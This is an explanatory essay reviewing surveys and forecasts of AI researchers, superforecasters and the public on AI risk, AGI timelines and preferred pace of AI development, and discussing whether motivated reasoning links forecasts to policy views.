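"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey that asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". About 35% chose slower progress (5% much slower), 27% the current speed and 38% faster (16% much faster). The question told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so a slowdown would not let a rival catch up. Someone who opposes an American pause for fear of China could therefore consistently answer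 "slower".

The median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. The share who gave them at least a 10% chance (38%) was close to the share who wanted slower progress (35%), but these were not necessarily the same people.

It is hard to tell from people's timelines whether they agree. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked other researchers the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116. Two researchers with the same view of the future could have looked 69 years apart because they got different questions.

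Most also expected a slow takeoff. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after it could do every task, and a 60% chance after 30 years. These forecasts are three years old, but they support Cotra's point that a date for AGI leaves out much of what a forecaster expects.

A newer survey connects preferred pace to beliefs more directly. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked when "we should build AGI". The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible.

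People's preferred timing for AGI was closely related to their views of its danger. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while people who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Field's map of the strongest correlations links preferred timing with beliefs about risk and control, and does not include the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. This suggests that views of risk matter more than expected dates. However, that statement is a poor measure of timelines because it combines a date with a judgment about what deserves worry.

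Field's sample is also small. Only about 10% of the people he emailed responded, and the 10 or so safety researchers came mostly from one fellowship program. Most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon".

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and they broadly agreed that AI could come to improve itself. They still disagreed about timelines and governance, and some thought certain remedies might be worse than the problem. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The interviews show that alarm about the same risk doesn't lead people to give the same policy advice, but 25 people are too few to show which of their other beliefs most affects that advice.

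Petitions measure preferences even less precisely. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signers of the July employee statement didn't want a pause, although their signatures could easily be mistaken for support for one.

Polls of the public, such as the Future of Life Institute's, have mostly asked about policy alone. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a poll in which 46% of *Live Science* readers wanted to halt AI development because of existential risks. Readers who choose to answer an online poll don't represent the public, and because the question combined the policy with a reason for it, we can't tell from the answers why people support the policy.

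The expert panel LEAP has the opposite limitation, because its forecasts don't show which policies the forecasters support. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted when AGI would arrive. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe and predicted when a major government would restrict the release of a model, which a person can expect while strongly opposing it.

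There is limited but fairly consistent evidence that people's risk estimates predict their support for slowing down AI. There is little evidence that the dates when they expect transformative AI also predict support, once their views of the risk are taken into account.

### Choosing the policy first

Even a strong correlation between fear of AI and support for slowing it down wouldn't show which causes which. Someone who dislikes big technology companies might want a ban first and then find arguments for catastrophe convincing, while someone who dislikes regulation might oppose a ban first and then find those arguments weak. This is motivated reasoning, in which a person's preferred conclusion affects what she accepts as evidence.

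Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how researchers asked. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are a little more stable, but people with opposite aims can both benefit from predicting an early date. A campaigner can use "AGI by 2029" to demand a ban, and a founder can use it to raise money. Some of the agreement about timelines might therefore come from shared incentives rather than shared evidence.

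One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the concerned group had more reason to deceive itself. The commenter argued that AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. Another commenter, responding to a related criticism, said that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on long theoretical arguments because they have no historical examples to use. If so, their reliance on theory is weak evidence of bias.

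Some of the concerned participants also lowered their risk estimates because governments had started to respond, when higher estimates would have helped the case for regulation. The evidence comes from a handful of people, but it suggests that they weren't simply choosing numbers to suit a policy.

Colleagues may influence people's forecasts more than policy preferences do. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds by 2030, and 32% if they didn't. The skeptics' estimate was 1% if superforecasters changed their minds and 0.02% otherwise. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat their peers' change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though loyalty to a group could produce the same pattern. If people take both their forecasts and their politics from the same colleagues, the two will be correlated even when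 neither causes the other.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing what people believe about risk and then checking whether their preferred pace changes too. Field ran a similar experiment, randomly assigning people one of four readings, including an excerpt from "Situational Awareness" and an ordinary news article about AI. But the readings barely changed anyone's beliefs, and only 87 people reached that stage, so the experiment couldn't show how a larger change in belief would affect the pace people prefer. Researchers could also follow the same people for years to see whether their forecasts usually change before or after their policy preferences.

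Such studies would also need to ask what a year's delay would achieve, not just about dates and catastrophe. Even if Vera and Tom agree on dates and catastrophe, motivated reasoning can push their estimates of the delay's effect to opposite sides of the delay test's threshold, and no one has the data to correct either of them.
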